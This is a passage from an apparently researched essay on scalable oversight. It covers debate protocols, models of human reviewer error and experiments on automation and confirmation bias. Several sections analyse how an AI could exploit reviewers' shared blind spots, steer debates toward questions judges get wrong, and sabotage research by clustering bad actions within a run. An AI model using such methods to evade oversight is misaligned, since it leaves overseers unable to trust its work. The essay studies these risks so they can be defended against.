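Joel and Ruth miss the same number of faults but need different remedies. Ruth needs training, better tools or work she understands. Joel can already tell faulty work from sound work, so a course about security bugs would do little to help him. He needs a reason to speak up. His manager might stop blaming reviewers for delays, or ask for a suspicion score instead of a verdict and set the threshold centrally.

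Joel's reluctance may be reasonable. With faults in 2% of changes, his threshold is best if a missed fault is about seven times as bad as a false alarm, and Mina's is best if it is 49 times as bad. The company has to decide which of them is closer to the truth, because signal detection theory doesn't determine the ratio.

The method has weaknesses. It assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for faulty and sound work. It also requires enough faults that have already been identified. If a company plants 20 faults and Joel catches ten, his true H could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A single d′ also averages over kinds of fault. Joel might be excellent at spotting visible bugs yet flag missing permission checks no more often than he flags sound code. His d′ for that kind of fault would be zero, and lowering his threshold would catch more of them only by flagging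 more of everything. Selection for approval favours such faults, so a company would do well to measure d′ separately for each kind it can name.

### Learning from mistaken feedback

Besides seeking better reviewers, we can accept that reviewers will be wrong and interpret their feedback accordingly. Lang and Forré (2025) propose this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In one early experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand had only moved in front of it. Ordinary RLHF treats their approval as feedback on what the hand did, whereas Lang and Forré would treat it as feedback on what the evaluators believed the hand did. Interpreted this way, the approval is accurate evidence that people want the ball grasped.

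To do this they describe behaviour by its features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole. The evaluator attaches a weight to each feature, positive for good ones and negative for bad ones. Two sums follow:

true value = sum over features of (amount actually present) × (weight)

feedback = sum over features of (amount the evaluator believes is present) × (weight)

The weights are the same in both. A developer who knows the feedback and the beliefs can work out the weights and use them to calculate the true value.

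This example simplifies Lang and Forré's four-feature coding example and uses invented numbers. A reviewer reads code that works but has a security hole. The reviewer misses the hole, believes the code is valid, and gives it a score of 2. The weight on validity must therefore be 2, but the weight on security holes could be anything, because the reviewer believed there was no hole to score. Weights of −5 and +5 both fit the feedback, and a system that settled on +5 would learn to add security holes.

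The reviewer then reads a second piece of code, which is also valid but has a hole obvious enough to notice, and scores it −3. Since validity contributes 2, the weight on holes must be −5. The developer can now calculate that the first piece's true value is 2 − 5 = −3, even though the reviewer scored it 2 and still hasn't noticed its hole.

Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of changes to the weights that would leave every feedback score the same but alter the true value of some behaviour. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the examples are varied enough that adding and subtracting them in suitable proportions can reproduce the true features of anything the AI could do. In practice, this means the evaluator must at least sometimes notice each kind of problem that can occur. Prior knowledge can fill some gaps. For example, a developer who knows that two weights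 are equal and opposite can work out one from the other.

This is a much weaker demand than asking reviewers to catch every fault. But the developer has to know what the reviewer believed, including that the reviewer overlooked the hole in the first piece of code, and nobody has an exact list of the features a person uses. Lang and Forré relax the requirement with "belief model covering". A substitute model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the true model allows, even if it uses quite different features. If the substitute also leaves no ambiguity, the developer can recover the right values from it without knowing the true model. However, a more flexible substitute can leave more ambiguity than the true model would.

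Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from a capable AI model, whose internal representations would supply the features. A second version of the model would need to misunderstand things the way the evaluator does. Developers might prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in training. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal and ran no experiments. A model can imitate a person's answers without sharing their blind spots internally. The theory also assumes that values are a simple weighted sum and that the covering is exact, and it is unclear how much worse the method does when the covering is slightly off. They warn that training an AI hard against the inferred values could expose errors that were harmless before.

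### Research that misleads without intent

Bowkis and colleagues consider how the overseer's limits affect a plan for making very powerful AI safe. Under the plan, AI agents do much of the research on aligning the next generation of agents. Researchers combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the chance that the next generation is not scheming. If that chance looks high enough, they deploy that generation and let it help assess the one after. Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers could be confident in an assessment that is catastrophically wrong, even if none of the agents schemes.

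The trouble comes from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People are good at spotting a bus in a photograph, which also has no clear criteria, but much worse at deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a larger one. Agents that learn tasks of the second kind from human feedback will inherit the flaws, and the people who gave that feedback may fail to notice them on review.

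Selection for approval, described earlier, is one reason to expect these errors to be harder to spot than those of human researchers. Most of the other reasons don't depend on it. Agents make mistakes that no human colleague would make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test to the model being tested. They produce more work than people can read carefully, and they may come to rely on arguments that people can't follow.

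Even correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If researchers start at even odds, and each result is twice as likely if the model is safe than if it is scheming, ten independent papers raise the odds of safety to 1,024 to 1, which puts the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption about how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than a single paper, which would leave the chance of scheming at about 33%. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and human reviewers also share biases.

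Scientists usually recover from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because they might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after a dangerous system has been deployed.

Bowkis and colleagues disagree here with the more hopeful victim-side writers. They would welcome better judges, better interfaces and structured deliberation, but think these probably won't be enough because human judgement has basic limits. They want agents that perform well on such tasks the first time. Developers might train agents on easier tasks and predict how the skill will transfer, or use scalable oversight to break hard judgements into easier ones. Existing methods of scalable oversight, however,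 have no good way to combine the easier judgements when their uncertainties are correlated.

Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about part of the problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). Companies that automate other sciences will face market pressure to learn how to evaluate the results, and Carlsmith expects much empirical alignment research to be within reach too by the time they succeed. He worries more about research that resembles philosophy or futurism, where people have a worse record. He and Bowkis and colleagues disagree partly about how cleanly the two kinds of research separate. Bowkis and colleagues hold that even a routine-looking experiment contains judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript, and that these affect what the whole body of evidence appears to show.

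### Unfamiliar settings and unlisted errors

Critics of the victim-side approach can fairly ask whether a catalogue of biases predicts anything in a new setting. Irving and Askell cite work that reproduces 14 known biases using simple gambles, but choosing between gambles is very different from reading several hundred lines of an agent's code. Voudouris and colleagues, proposing a workshop on the cognitive science of alignment, acknowledge that researchers have rarely applied the literature on biases to people judging open-ended text. A list also gives little guidance when two biases predict opposite errors. Reviewers may follow an AI assistant uncritically or ignore it out of overconfidence, and UK AISI still treats it as an open question which they tend to do.

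Irving and Askell answer that overseeing AI is closer to engineering than to ordinary social science. Psychologists want results that hold for people in everyday life, whereas developers can train the judges, replace the poor ones and change the questions. Developers may only need to know that one way of running a debate is reliably better than another, even if nobody can say how accurate either will be with future systems. Where people turn out to be bad judges, developers can try to stop the AI from pretending to answer.

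This answer is convincing for work like Joel's, where a company can plant faults and count how many he finds. The company can then measure its own reviewers on its own code and doesn't need a catalogue. The answer is weaker for questions whose answers nobody knows, which are the ones where people most want scalable oversight. Experimenters have to use questions they can already answer and hope that the results carry over.

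A harder problem is that an opponent can look for errors nobody has listed. After fourteen known biases are fixed, a system under selection for approval can still exploit a fifteenth, even if it can't identify that bias. How much this matters depends on what alignment is like. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of an October 2025 talk by Geoffrey Irving, describes two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", capable systems find and exploit any gap in their training or oversight, so safeguards must hold in the worst case. In "Basinland", alignment is difficult but nothing is searching for the gaps, and training that gets close enough to good behaviour can tolerate some error. Reducing a reviewer's ordinary error rate would help a lot in Basinland and perhaps very little in Adversaria. Irving doesn't claim to know which world we are in.

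Modelling the overseer can still help against an opponent, provided the model explains why errors happen instead of just listing them. If reviewers miss the dropped check because they don't know how the site handles permissions, they will probably miss other permission faults, including ones nobody has thought of. Lang and Forré's covering models also don't need a list of errors, but they do need to reproduce the evaluator's blind spots. A general account of ignorance or inattention only narrows down where to look, though, and somebody still has to search for the faults that get through.

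In 2019, Irving and Askell wanted to measure how well people judge when the debaters are as good as possible, but they accepted that human volunteers might be poor liars. They worried most that experiments would make a method look sound when it doesn't work. For the same reason, they thought a failure could be more informative than a success. If people can't pick out the truth when amateurs are lying to them, there is little reason to expect them to do better against a more capable AI.

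## The case for joining the two models

A company that knows which faults its reviewers miss still needs to know how often its AI agents will submit them. Under the joined view, victim-side research should therefore establish where and how often overseers err, and attacker-side research should examine what an opponent could do with those errors.

Some researchers already work on both models. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, and Marie Buhl, who has sketched a safety case based on it, co-wrote a paper with Voudouris and others that names five limits on human supervision.

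Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes the connection in terms of two rewards. R is the reward an AI receives in training, for instance when a reviewer approves its code, and R* is the reward it would receive if the reviewer judged correctly. The gap between them doesn't always matter, but an AI that understands human error well enough to predict the gap may learn to exploit it, like a student who knowingly writes flawed answers that a less intelligent teacher will mark highly. Victim-side models address how large the gap is and on which questions it occurs, while attacker-side models address whether an AI can learn to predict it.

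### Three reviewers who each err on 2% of questions

A reviewer errs on 2% of ordinary questions. To reduce this, the company adds two equally good reviewers and goes with the majority. If their errors are random and independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them slip on the same question:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

That is about 0.12%. If all three share the same systematic error, they are always wrong together, and the panel still errs on 2%.

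Now suppose an AI can influence which questions the panel sees. It draws half of them from the kind that all three always get wrong, and the other half are ordinary:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 2% = 51%

If the errors are random, no such kind of question exists, and the AI gains nothing by choosing among questions unless it can resubmit the same work until it passes.

| Reviewers' errors | One reviewer, ordinary questions | Majority of three, ordinary questions | Majority of three, half the questions chosen by the AI |
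|---|---|---|---|
| Random and independent | 2% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Systematic and shared | 2% | 2% | 51% |

The company can't tell from one reviewer's record which row it is in, but it can find out by giving two reviewers the same 10,000 questions. Each will get about 200 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about four questions, but if they share a systematic error, they will miss the same 200. This experiment is ordinary victim-side research and doesn't need an AI.

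Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between the rows. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda describes human biases as highly correlated across judges and over time, which puts reviewers closer to the second row than the first. If half of each reviewer's 2% error rate is shared and half is random, a majority of three errs on about 1.03% of ordinary questions. Nearly all of the remaining errors are the shared ones, which an AI could exploit.

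The 51% figure depends on how well the AI can find the bad questions, which the experiment with two reviewers did not measure. But even an AI that wasn't very good at finding them, drawing only 8% of its questions from the bad kind, would raise the panel's error rate from 2% to nearly 10%.

### Irving's rule for errors in unknown places

Bowkis and colleagues point out that most scalable oversight methods assume one person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. In May 2025, Irving proposed a weaker assumption and a debate rule to go with it in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

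Irving models the person as a stochastic oracle, H, which a procedure can query but not inspect, and whose answers vary somewhat. Debate is a shortcut for a much larger computation, M, that would follow every branch of an argument and query H at the end of each one. Running M would take far too much computation, but the theory of debate assumes that its answer would be safe. M can handle random errors by querying H enough times. To handle systematic errors, it would have to reach the same conclusion through different questions, which Irving considers a demanding requirement.

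So Irving assumes only that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ, without specifying which ones. He hopes researchers can deal with known errors by other means. He wants an assumption that is plausible to begin with, that experiments can check and that theorists can use in proofs, so cognitive scientists and theorists should choose it together.

In the debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may also mark certain questions and replace H's answers to them with anything he likes. The marked questions can make up at most a fraction ε of all questions, measured by μ.

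Suppose Alice's claim is false, and she could win only because H gets some questions wrong. By assumption, those questions make up at most ε of the total, so Bob can mark them and put in the right answers, and Alice loses. Bob can also use the rule against true claims by overwriting correct answers. When both sides play perfectly, Alice wins if and only if some argument for her claim survives whatever Bob overwrites.

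For example, if there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, Bob may overwrite ten answers. If Alice's claim depends on a single answer, Bob overwrites it and wins, whether or not the claim is true. If the claim depends on the majority of 30 separate answers, all of which support it, Bob can reverse only ten of them, so 20 still support the claim and Alice wins.

This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A more realistic Bob could mark only sets of questions that have a short description, and people's errors may not form such a set. Irving suspected that something useful would still hold, but wasn't confident.

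A complete list of marked questions would be far too long for even an unlimited Bob to write down. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent. The system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the argument begins. Whenever a question comes up, Cliff decides whether to mark it, and the system then resets Cliff so that one decision can't influence the next. To check that Cliff stays within the limit, the system draws sample questions from μ. With an ε of 1%, Cliff should mark no more than about ten in every 1,000.

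The difficulty is that Cliff must work out in advance what to do about questions the debate may never reach. Irving considered building Cliff gradually as the debate proceeds, but questions in different branches can overlap, so there is no simple way to divide the allowance among the branches.

### The questions people meet and the questions debaters produce

Bob's limit depends on μ, and Irving describes two quite different candidates for it. The natural distribution might be the mix of questions that people normally receive. The induced distribution is the mix that reaches people at the end of debates, once the debaters have learned to play well.

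A simple bound relates the two. Let K be the largest factor by which debate makes any question more common than it naturally is. If people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of natural questions, then

error rate on induced questions ≤ K × ε

In the three-reviewer example, the questions that everyone gets wrong make up 2% of ordinary questions. The AI draws half of its questions from this 2%, which makes them 25 times as common. The other half are ordinary questions, which include them at the usual rate and add another 0.5. K is therefore 25.5, and 25.5 × 2% gives the 51% from before. Once K reaches 50, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. K could easily exceed 50 in debates about new research, because they would raise questions that people almost never meet otherwise.

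A developer could avoid K by measuring ε directly on the induced distribution. That distribution is known, since anyone running the debates can see which questions they produce, whereas the natural distribution may be unknown. But a low ε is much harder to believe on the induced distribution, because people have little track record on its questions and the debaters have learned to steer towards the ones that win. Further training also changes the mix of questions, so an error rate measured last month may no longer apply. Irving stresses that the claim about ε is an assumption whichever distribution one chooses.

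The same difficulty arises with only one AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a protocol in which a person accepts or rejects a claim based only on a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. The AI's answers can influence which question comes next, so the limit has to hold after every possible history of the dialogue. Suppose there are five checks and each passes a false claim at most 10% of the time, whatever came before. A false claim then has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing all five. If the 10% is only an average, each check might work perfectly after nine kinds of conversation and fail completely after the tenth. An AI that could always steer towards the tenth kind would get every false claim through.

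### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, who had written in 2018 about AIs corrupting human values, replied to Irving's post with two objections. The first was that nobody could check ε by experiment, because many of the questions we would want people to answer have no source of correct answers to compare theirs with.

Irving had two answers. In some cases, we can get more accurate judgements by spending more, for instance on a team of experts with plenty of time. If we also know μ, which Irving concedes is hard, we can learn something about ε by comparing the team's answers with ordinary judgements. For example, a company could draw 300 questions at random from μ and give them to both its reviewers and a team of experts. If the two groups agree on all 300, the company can be about 95% confident that its reviewers depart from the experts on fewer than 1% of such questions. To show that the rate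 is below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 questions. However many questions it used, the company would not detect mistakes that the experts make too.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related way to get correct answers, using tasks that are easy for an expert to judge and hard for anyone else. Researchers can then see how much an oversight method helps the non-experts. This is useful for comparing methods, but it still leaves out questions that are too hard for the experts.

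Irving's other answer was for developers to raise ε until it started to hinder progress on, say, safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this wasn't a great option but expected that developers would have to set many safety parameters this way. This method doesn't measure how often people err. The resulting ε is roughly the largest error rate that developers can guard against without hindering their work, and people's real error rate may be higher.

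Dai's second objection was that very few claims might survive Bob's rule. Dai's example replaces the person with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about whether one particular program stops, and μ treats all programs as equally likely. Only a tiny fraction of programs have any bearing on this one, so Bob can overwrite all of the oracle's relevant answers. Alice then wins only if she could have proved the answer without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how far the analogy applies to people, and noted that it assumes Bob chooses what to mark after learning the question. That assumption seems to hold in the version with Cliff, because the debate starts from the question and the system copies Bob afterwards.

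The problem looks just as serious for code. Questions about one company's order page are a tiny share of all the questions people answer about software, so Bob could overwrite every answer about the page and stay far below 1%. The invented case with 1,000 questions was more favorable to Alice because 30 of them, or 3%, were relevant to the claim.

A narrower μ would help Alice. If μ covers only questions that come up in debates about this particular change, Bob can overwrite just 1% of them, and a well-supported claim can survive. But the proposal then assumes that people are right on 99% of those questions, and reviewers who don't understand the site's permissions could easily do worse. Broadening μ makes that assumption more believable but lets Bob defeat almost any claim. This trade-off seems to be the main obstacle to the proposal, and better measurements of people wouldn't remove it.

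Irving's reply to Dai dealt only with how to set ε. Lowering ε when it blocks progress should save some true claims, but in the halting example even a very small ε defeats Alice.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected from the victim's side that we need a much more complex theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or being manipulated. Some of these conditions produce mostly random errors, while manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. A single ε treats them all alike. The model could include these circumstances by counting them as part of the question, so that a code change reviewed at the end of a long shift is a different question from the same change reviewed in the morning. The mathematics allows this, but it would make μ even harder to know. It would also give an AI more questions to choose from, since an agent can influence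 how much a reviewer has to read and when.

### Human error in a safety case

A company deciding whether to use an AI system needs to know how common people's errors are and what they could lead to. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines the two for a hypothetical agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. Training by debate is supposed to make the agent honest most of the time, and the rest of the argument tries to show that this is enough.

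Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to average out during training, so they look for a limit on systematic ones. They need two limits, because a model that imitates human judges would decide the debates. The first is on how far human judgments depart from the truth, and the second is on how inaccurately the model imitates them. Trial debates could provide evidence for the first limit. In mathematics, researchers can compare human verdicts with correct answers, and elsewhere they can at least look for known biases.

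The gaps in this evidence resemble those Dai pointed to. Results from mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, there may be unidentified biases, and it is unclear how low the systematic error has to be. Buhl and colleagues make the task easier by limiting the agent to technical questions about AI research, where they expect less systematic bias, and excluding value judgements. They also suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong, much like Bob's rule.

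On the attacker's side, they assume that every error the agent still makes does as much harm as possible, as if a highly competent saboteur had chosen it, because they can't tell where human judgement fails. Safety then depends on ensuring that a few bad actions can't do much damage. In their example, the agent works for 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. If effective sabotage takes Z bad actions, the developers have to show that the agent is very unlikely to take that many in one run.

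This calculation depends heavily on whether errors are random or chosen. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, sabotage requires ten bad actions in one run, and 0.1% of actions are bad on average, or one per run. If bad actions occur independently at random, the chance of ten or more in the same run is about one in nine million. But an agent could have the same average by choosing to take ten bad actions in one run out of every ten and none in the others. Its sabotage would then succeed in a tenth of its runs.

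Resetting the datacentre stops bad actions from building up from one run to the next, but it doesn't prevent this kind of bunching within a run. Buhl and colleagues would also keep training the agent during each run, which should discourage the bad actions that debate can catch. The ones human judges systematically miss would remain, so the argument still needs a good account of those judges. They also say that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

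### Combining the theory with experiments

The newer debate protocols have not closed this gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work, and UK AISI lists as an open problem whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit human bias.

A result from October 2026 suggests that theorists can't get much further without knowing more about people. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a protocol that handles the same class of stable problems as prover-estimator debate and is simpler to carry out. The paper also proves that this protocol is instance optimal, which roughly means that no other protocol can do better on any particular problem without further structural assumptions about human judgements. A better protocol might use the assumption that people's errors cluster on certain subjects, or that people are less confident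 when they are wrong, but only experiments with people can show whether such an assumption is true.

Those experiments would also need an opponent. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an AI agent hide errors in a set of research papers while another team, with help from agents, tries to catch them. The researchers would record the type and severity of the errors that got through under different review processes. This would measure people's mistakes on work that somebody had deliberately made hard to check.

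A 2025 proposal would combine the two approaches in a debate. It would use signal detection measures such as d′ to assess how well judges tell true claims from misleading ones, and it would tune a debater on data from human psychology experiments. The design is untested, and it isn't clear that tuning a model on laboratory tasks would make it better at misleading a judge in open argument.

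## Automation bias and confirmation bias when nobody is attacking

To interpret an experiment in which an AI agent hides errors, researchers would also need to know what share of errors the same people miss when nobody has hidden them. If that rate is already high, some of the misses that look like exploitation would have happened anyway.

People who rely on automated advice can make two kinds of error. They make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the company with the faulty order page has a second AI read each change before the reviewer does. If this AI wrongly reports that the permission check is intact and the reviewer believes it, the reviewer makes an error of commission, and customers can read one another's orders. If the AI flags only two badly named variables and the reviewer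 checks nothing else, the same fault gets through because of an error of omission.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) describes the second pattern in people searching through text or images, who get tired and may look only at what the AI has highlighted. Most of the experiments below measure errors of commission, which are easier to stage because researchers can supply a wrong answer and count how many people accept it.

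A person who accepts a wrong answer from an automated system might have made the same mistake alone, so acceptance by itself does not prove automation bias. To show the bias, researchers need to compare people who got the wrong advice from the system with people who got no advice, correct advice, or the same wrong advice from a human. Not every study makes this comparison.

### Annotators checking emissions figures

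Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran one of the largest recent experiments, with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure above each table, labelled "according to the AI", was correct. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures by hand, copying the kinds of mistake language models had made on the same task. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

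The experiment randomly varied three conditions. Some workers had to correct any figure they rejected, while others could just reject it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the top tenth.

Having to supply the right figure made people reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Overall, 68% of their verdicts were correct, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to supply it. After adjusting for workers' characteristics, Beck and colleagues found no difference in accuracy. The abstract presents the extra work as a cause of overreliance, but the results look more like Joel's problem in the earlier example, a higher threshold for objecting with little change in the ability to tell right figures from wrong ones.

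Neither of the other two conditions had a clear effect. People who had just seen three wrong figures in a row were about as likely to accept the next wrong one as people who had seen three right ones. The bonus did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it was small or people were already trying.

Attitudes towards AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about these attitudes. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more of the errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall despite raising more false alarms. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their higher accuracy.

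The widest differences were between kinds of error. Workers caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. On one table the AI's figure was right, but recognising this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it. The rest overruled a correct AI, so they weren't deferring to it. Every worker saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have missed without one. At least on the hardest tables, not knowing the accounting rules seems a better explanation than automation bias.

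### The same wrong grade from a colleague and from an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ruled out ignorance as an explanation for missed errors. They showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was right and the work deserved 2. They told half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and the other half that an AI had. Each teacher then graded the exercise themselves.

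The study measured how far that grade was from the deserved one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. In the harsh version, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points when the proposal came from a colleague and 1.58 when it came from an AI. After the study adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague average. In the lenient version, the averages were 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

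The 22% is evidence of automation bias, because the exercise and the grade were identical and only the label changed. But most of the error did not depend on the label. Teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague still left almost half of the three-point mistake in place, even though they had the evidence against it in front of them. The experiment had no group that graded without a proposal, so some of the remaining error may be ordinary disagreement about what the work deserved.

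The direction of the effect also matters for AI oversight, because a false approval resembles the lenient version, in which poor work gets a better mark than it should. Teachers gave the AI more benefit of the doubt than they gave a colleague only when it was too strict, not when it was too lenient. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence." The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after grading, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions.

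The effect in the harsh version was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' margins of error overlap. Still, the results don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with AI are better at catching its mistakes.

### Doctors given a wrong diagnosis

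*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan that tested whether training helps. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

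Doctors offered unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered altered ones scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time and the second group's 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, accuracy of the leading diagnosis fell by about 29 percentage points on them, twice the average drop. Consulting the AI was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in each group did so.

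The course didn't make the doctors immune, but it may still have helped. All of them had taken it, so the trial couldn't measure its effect. The trial also had no group working without advice, so some of the gap may come from right advice helping the first group on the three cases where the second group got wrong advice.

The researchers inserted those errors deliberately. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) instead left GPT-4's own mistakes uncorrected. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others got the model's diagnosis with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as a ranked list of five possibilities.

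Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. The other two formats gave no clear improvement. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 25 to 31% of the time after seeing the plain answer, about 30% after seeing the reasoning, and 63 to 80% after seeing the list with a wrong first entry. These rates are based on only four to seven wrong cases per format, and the cases were not always the same. Some radiologists would presumably have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided. Even so, the study shows how AI advice can raise a group's overall accuracy while some members repeat the AI's errors.

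### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

Scalable oversight is meant to help people oversee AI that often knows more than they do. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on people in this position. They studied confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who knows that a model is usually right expects its next answer to be right before checking anything.

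In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban, so that few participants would know the answers. Each person made a first guess, then chatted freely with GPT-3.5 and gave a final answer with a probability. The researchers had tested the questions on the model beforehand and chosen them so that it answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. They also gave participants tips from earlier research for questioning the model, such as asking for specific facts first and testing each answer separately.

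People were right on 55% of the questions before the chat and 71% after it. The model alone was right on 75%, so they would have done better to copy its answers. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. The average shift would take someone from 50% confidence in the model's answer to about 82% when it was right and about 69% when it was wrong.

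Participants still reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 conversations in which the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 and found that the model had given the right answer during the chat in 20 of them. Another 12 were explained by slips, prior knowledge, outside help or luck. In the remaining 40, participants had got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by combining its replies. By that count, questioning exposed about one in five of the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues add that looking for contradictions probably won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

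Before the chat, half the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This setup resembles a simple form of debate. Considering the opposite view is known to reduce confirmation bias, and it helped somewhat here. These participants moved less towards the model's answer than the others did, and they were right significantly more often when the model was wrong.

Yet the arguments did not clearly improve accuracy overall. Participants who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. One reason is that the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 16 percentage points on those questions would add only four points to the total, which a study of this size can easily fail to detect. The participants who had not read the arguments also gave better-calibrated probabilities,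 because trusting a model that is right 75% of the time usually leads to the right answer.

Two-sided arguments look promising if the overseer's job is to catch the model when it is wrong, though they did little for the aim of answering as many questions as possible. But Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis of the wrong answers in advance, so someone would need to repeat it.

### Twenty minutes of online research

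The participants in the first experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and had nothing to check the model against. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability, read an answer from GPT-4, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, and gave a final probability. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions. Half the freelancers also received six questions from the model that they could research to test its answer.

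The suggestions didn't help. Freelancers who had them were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Poor suggestions may be part of the reason, since experts judged that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first wave of 67 people, those with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse. A second wave of 39, who earned $15 for each right answer, showed no difference.

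After their research, freelancers in both groups became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One freelancer wrote that they had no choice but to lean towards the AI's answer because it was right more often than not. Confidence in wrong answers still rose in the second wave, despite the payments.

Some growth in confidence can be reasonable. Suppose a person is 75% sure of an answer, and research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time but never cast doubt on a right one. If the person searches and finds nothing, they should become about 81% sure:

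0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.81

Some of these answers will still be wrong. But in the 30% of wrong cases where research exposes the mistake, confidence should fall to zero. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore drop from 75% to about 57%, but in the experiment it rose. The freelancers must have overestimated how strongly weak evidence supported the answers, unless the web is unusually misleading on the questions the model got wrong. This is possible, since there were only 12 such questions.

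The scores of 73% and 74% are close to the 75% that anyone could have earned by always agreeing with the model. Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Recchia and colleagues report that two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people who were not part of the randomised comparison are weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if seeing the model's answer moved the scores of both good and bad researchers towards the model's own. A company that hires an excellent reviewer might lose much of the benefit by showing them the AI's verdict first.

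### Why an earlier experiment looked better

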